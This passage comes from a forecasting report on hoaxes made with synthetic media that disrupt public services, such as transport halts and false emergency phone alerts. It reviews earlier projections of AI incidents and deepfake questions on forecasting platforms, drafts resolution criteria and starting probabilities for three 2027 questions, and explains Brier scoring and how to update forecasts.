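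The synthetic share would probably change next, though it could rise without any increase in risk if hoaxers were only switching methods. The fixed list would follow once enough fakes got through to attract reporters. Median time and cost per event would probably change last, since both need many completed cases, and a single long search or expensive accident could shift them without any trend.

The indicators are most useful together. If the logs rise while the fixed list stays flat, then probably either staff are catching the extra fakes or reporters have stopped covering them. The logs also record hours lost, and the total would stay flat if staff were catching the fakes but rise if the press were missing disruptions. If the logs, the fixed list and the total number of hoaxes all rose together for longer than a wave usually lasts, the most likely explanation would be a real increase in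 disruptions.

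## How have earlier forecasts fared, and how should new questions be written?

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how often synthetic media will disrupt services. The closest attempts are projections of all AI incidents and a few public questions about deepfakes. Most are hard to score because what they counted has changed or their wording left too much to the judge's discretion.

### Projections of AI incidents

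*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projected the OECD Monitor's monthly count of incidents and hazards up to 2030, using data from January 2018 to October 2024. The count averaged about 20 in 2018, passed 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

They used exponential smoothing, which turns a series into a running average that gives recent months the most weight. In its simplest form,

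new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

where α is a number between 0 and 1. To project growth, forecasters smooth the trend in the same way and extend it. The paper has three scenarios for 2030: more than 2,500 a month in the worst case, around 1,000 in the average case, and fewer than in 2024 in the best case.

Almost any outcome would fit one of these scenarios, and the paper gives no probabilities for them. It links the worst case to unchecked adoption of AI and the best to strong regulation. But exponential smoothing uses only past counts, so it cannot estimate what regulation would do.

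A steady climb from 844 a month in early 2024 to 2,500 in 2030 would have reached about 1,400 by autumn 2026. OECD's *AIM*, the Monitor's public page, listed about 16,379 entries on 14 July 2026, 17,629 on 14 September and 19,565 on 2 December. That is about 610 new entries a month in the summer and 745 in the autumn, though some may be older events that the OECD added late. On this comparison, the monthly count has fallen 12% from its peak of 844, and the best case looks closest.

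The comparison is unsound because the paper's data end just before the OECD changed its method and began relabelling older entries. Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* relays a later chart of the Monitor's data, which shows just over 200 incidents a month in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. If the chart covers all kinds of incident, which it may not, the count has more than tripled since early 2024.

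The newer figures also leave the future count uncertain. If it rose from 500 to 745 in about ten months, linear growth would bring it to about 1,700 a month at the start of 2030. Growth at the same percentage rate would bring it to about 3,500, well above the paper's worst case.

Even a correct projection would provide little information about halted trains. Of the nine entries dated 2 December 2026 at the top of the Monitor's page, five were warnings or official advice, including Elon Musk's comments on human extinction and the Greek prime minister's remarks to students about deepfakes. Another entry, OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), comes from a general article about deepfakes becoming more common, so an article about a rise in incidents can itself add to the count.

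*AI Incident Forecasting*, which won first place in a forecasting hackathon, used the smaller AI Incident Database and predicted that incidents could increase six- to elevenfold within five years, or 43% to 62% a year. The database logged 346 incidents in 2025, 179 of them deepfakes, according to TechRound (2026). That is about 48% more than Stanford's figure of 233 for 2024, which is within the predicted range. But part of the database's growth comes from its editors working through older news, so the forecast could come true even if AI doesn't cause harm more often.

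### Preparing for the wrong deepfakes

In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that researchers spent nearly a decade preparing for faked videos of public figures, while the harm came from elsewhere. Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) concerned video of public figures and 111 concerned audio, almost all of it pre-recorded. One concerned intimate images made by peers, one concerned material shared in messaging apps, and none concerned live fakes.

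Raza presents these numbers alongside evidence of harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the suspects were minors. Voice-clone scams targeted families and finance workers. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided any of the major national elections of 2024.

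The mismatch is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Raza measures harm in victims, complaints, videos and dollars, which cannot be combined into a single share to compare with the 71%. Keyword rules sorted the papers, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The corpus also under-represents security conferences, where some of the work on intimate images appears, and the incident data come mainly from English-language and Western sources.

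The number of papers is also weak evidence of what researchers expected. As Raza acknowledges, researchers can freely share videos of politicians but not intimate images of private people, so their choice of topic partly reflects the available data. The finding about elections is also narrow because it leaves out audio, such as the fake recording of a Slovak candidate that circulated just before the 2023 vote. Few fakes of any kind could be shown to have decided an election.

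Raza considers the objection that preparation deterred the political fakes. Journalists and ordinary users, not detection software, identified most of the fakes that appeared, and there is no record of the software suppressing a dangerous one. This makes deterrence unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because a hoaxer who never tried would leave no record.

Raza's categories do not include operational disruptions, but these follow a similar pattern. Most known cases began with a private person fooling a relative, a colleague or a neighbour. A forecaster writing questions in mid-2023 would probably have had the Pentagon picture in mind and asked about fake attacks on famous buildings rather than strangers on doorsteps.

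### What forecasting platforms asked

Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that the site combines probabilities from its users, unlike a market, where people buy and sell shares. Three of its questions about deepfakes have been settled. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked whether such an attempt would reach the front page of a major news source. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for the loss. Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* asked whether such a video would get two million views in 2018.

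The forecasts on display are the last ones before each question closed. Forecasters already knew most of what had happened by then, which helps explain why the forecasts look good. Metaculus also scores the crowd over the whole time a question was open, with 0 for a steady 50% forecast and 100 for perfect foresight. The table converts each score into the steady forecast that would have produced it.

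| Question | Last forecast | Equivalent steady forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging deepfake on a front page in 2023 | 75% | 62% | Yes |
| Politician blames a lost election on a deepfake | 1% | 65% | No |
| Deepfake of a 2018 candidate gets two million views | 20% | 23% | No |

The politician question scored −51.7, about what a constant 65% forecast would have earned. The crowd apparently spent much of the period thinking that a losing politician would probably blame a deepfake, and its forecast reached 1% only near the end.

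The problem with the front-page question is that "successful", "real damage" and "major" are all open to interpretation. Metaculus did not settle the question until March 2024. If the crowd still gave only 75% on the last day of 2023, its remaining doubt must have been mostly about how the judge would read those words.

Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official* was a play-money market on whether such a deepfake would lead to a military incident involving American troops by 7 October 2025. Traders put the chance at 11% while it was open, and it resolved as No. None of these platforms seems to have had a question about a halted train, a closed school or a false emergency alert.

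Expert surveys are even rarer. *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials* (Frick, 2023) compares forecasters on INFER, a crowd platform, with experts attending a seminar on disinformation. The forecasters gave lower probabilities on all six questions. They put the chance of more bans on AI models at 36%, for example, while the experts put it at 54%. The experts appear to have expected faster change, but Frick wrote before the questions were due to be settled, so the comparison doesn't show which group was right.

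Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) is a better model for question writers. It asked how many healthcare incidents the OECD Monitor would record from February to May 2026, and specified which filter to select and which monthly figures to add. It also gave the totals for the same months of 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). On the opening day, the crowd gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134 and only 2% to 165 or more, although another rise as steep as the previous year's would have produced about 180. The answer could still change if the OECD relabels entries before it is due.

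### Rules for settling a question

The resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether a forecast came true, should specify the event, place, period, threshold, accepted sources and who decides the outcome. A panel of three people who have not made forecasts on the question could decide by majority vote and publish their reasons.

Questions need a separate rule for cases where AI's role is in doubt. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* requires official confirmation that AI was directly involved, but not proof that the incident would have been impossible without it. That standard of proof matches the causal test for a disruption, but requiring official confirmation is too strict if the aim is to count cases like Carlisle Bridge, where no official body has confirmed how the picture was made.

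A workable rule would count a case if an authority, fact-checker or news organisation that examined the material has published reasons for thinking AI made it, and nobody has since shown otherwise. Carlisle Bridge would count because of the BBC's check. A second, otherwise identical question could require an admission or an official finding. The difference between the two forecasts would then show how much the first depends on suspected cases.

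Long chains of conditions tend to make forecasters overconfident. *A criminal conviction will explicitly cite deepfake technology* gives an 80% chance that a court will convict someone by the end of 2027 in a case where it finds that deepfakes caused more than $10 million in damage. The rules are clear, but they require a conviction, an explicit mention of the technology, a damage figure set by the court and a causal link. For a single case to have an 80% chance of meeting all four conditions, each would need a chance of about 95%, given the ones before it. The forecast is therefore reasonable only if several large cases are already well advanced.

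### Three questions for 2027

The questions below cover events anywhere in the world that begin in 2027. The panel would settle the first two by 31 March 2028, and the third by the end of 2028 because costs take longer to appear.

| | Transport halt | False emergency alert | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will synthetic media cause a transport operator to stop a service? | Will synthetic media cause a public authority to send a false alert to phones? | Will one disruption caused by synthetic media cost more than $1 million? |
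| Threshold | A line, station, airport, port or road closed for at least 60 minutes | One alert through an official phone-warning system, with a false danger or location | Direct costs to all organisations, at the exchange rate on the day |
| Accepted sources | The operator or regulator, or two independent news reports | The issuing authority, or two independent news reports | Published accounts, a court, a regulator or an auditor |
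| Not counted | Slower running, recycled footage | Social media posts, tests | Fraud, falls in share prices, the value of lives lost |
| Starting probability | 24% | 43% | 7% |

Several of these details are based on known cases. A rule requiring an imaginary danger would exclude the Daejeon alert, because the wolf was real and only its location was false. The bear warning in Onagawa and the snake warning in Santa Ana went out on social media, where it is hard to tell which posts are official alerts, so the question covers only phone-warning systems.

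Manifold's question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage and considers only single events. The single-event rule is worth copying because it stops a judge from adding up many small cases. The $10 million per death rule would not work with a threshold of $1 million, because one death would meet the threshold regardless of what the disruption cost.

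### How to reach the starting probabilities

The first two probabilities use the Jeffreys formula, as in the earlier forecast for railways. Searches for 2023 and 2024 were limited, so each of those years counts as half a year, which makes T, the length of the record, three years instead of four.

Counting the one known transport halt, at Carlisle Bridge, gives an estimate of 35%. Excluding it, because it prompted the question, gives 13%. The midpoint is 24%, slightly higher than the earlier figure of 20% for railways, because this question covers all transport and counts suspected AI material.

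Two false phone alerts are known. The second was in Câmpina, Romania, on 18 October 2026, when residents received a warning through RO-ALERT, the national phone-alert system, that a bear was on a street. Agerpres' *Prahova* (2026) reports that someone had called the emergency number, 112, because of a photo received on WhatsApp. Gendarmes went to the street and found that nobody there had seen a bear. The photo was AI-generated, and none of the people who had forwarded it could name its source. The bear in the photo had five legs, according to the OECD. The case brings the number of documented disruptions to at least 30.

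With two alerts, the formula gives 51%. Leaving out the first, in Daejeon, gives 35%, and the midpoint is 43%.

The loss question needs a different method, because none of the known cases has a published cost anywhere near $1 million. The cases from 2025 and 2026 average 14 a year. If one in 50 costs more than $1 million and an accepted source publishes the figure for one in four of those, the expected number of published losses above $1 million is 14 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.07 a year, or about a 7% chance of at least one. Both fractions are guesses, and doubling both would raise the chance to 24%, so this is the least reliable of the three estimates.

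### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 11% forecast for a military incident scores (0.11 − 0)² = 0.012. If the incident had happened, the score would have been (0.11 − 1)² = 0.79. A forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions.

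The last forecasts on the three settled Metaculus questions average 0.03, which looks excellent, but the equivalent steady forecasts average 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always scores. Three questions are too few to judge how well the crowd forecasts.

Rare events make skill even harder to see, because a forecaster can score well by always predicting nothing will happen. Suppose ten independent events each have a true chance of 5%. One forecaster correctly says 5% for each, and another says 0%. There is about a 60% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0% gets the better score.

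Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many questions. If one forecaster correctly says 5% and another says 10%, the first will have a better Brier score by an average of only 0.0025 per question. The standard deviation of that gap on a single question is about 0.022, almost nine times as large. It would take about 300 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than luck.

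A question writer can get more forecasts from one subject by splitting it into narrower questions. Asking about transport halts in each of 25 countries in each quarter of 2027 gives 100 questions instead of one. A popular joke could cause halts in several countries at once, so these questions are not fully independent and provide less information than 100 separate ones. Questions about alerts, school closures and searches would add more, since a forecaster who understands how institutions respond to fakes should do well on all of them.

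### When to change a forecast

The false phone alert in Câmpina is an example of news that should change a forecast a lot. Before 18 October 2026, the only known case was Daejeon's, so the record was the same as for transport halts and the starting probability was 24%. The second alert raised it to 43%, which multiplied the odds of a Yes by 2.4, from about 0.32 to about 0.75. One more case changes an estimate this much only when the record is short. For disruptions of every kind, with about 30 known cases, another would raise the estimated rate by only 3%.

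The forecast should then fall as 2027 passes without an alert. By the end of June, the record (T) would be 3.5 years long and only half a year would remain, so the same calculation would give 23%.

For the transport question, the table gives the size of several possible changes from the starting 24%.

| News | New probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A second qualifying halt before 2027 begins | 43% | Two known events instead of one |
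| No halt by the end of June 2027 | 12% | A longer record and half the time left |
| Proof that someone made the Carlisle Bridge picture without AI | 13% | No known events |
| Control-room logs from many railways show twice as many fakes | Up to 42% | Twice the rate, if staff respond as before |
| One fake reaches a control room but trains keep running | About 24% | More attempts, but better checking |
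| The OECD Monitor's total rises by half | 24% | Mostly unrelated incidents and press attention |
| A cheaper image generator appears | 24% | Edited photos are already almost free |

A forecaster should write down these changes before the year begins. Otherwise a dramatic video in the news could change the forecast more than a dull log showing twice as many fakes.
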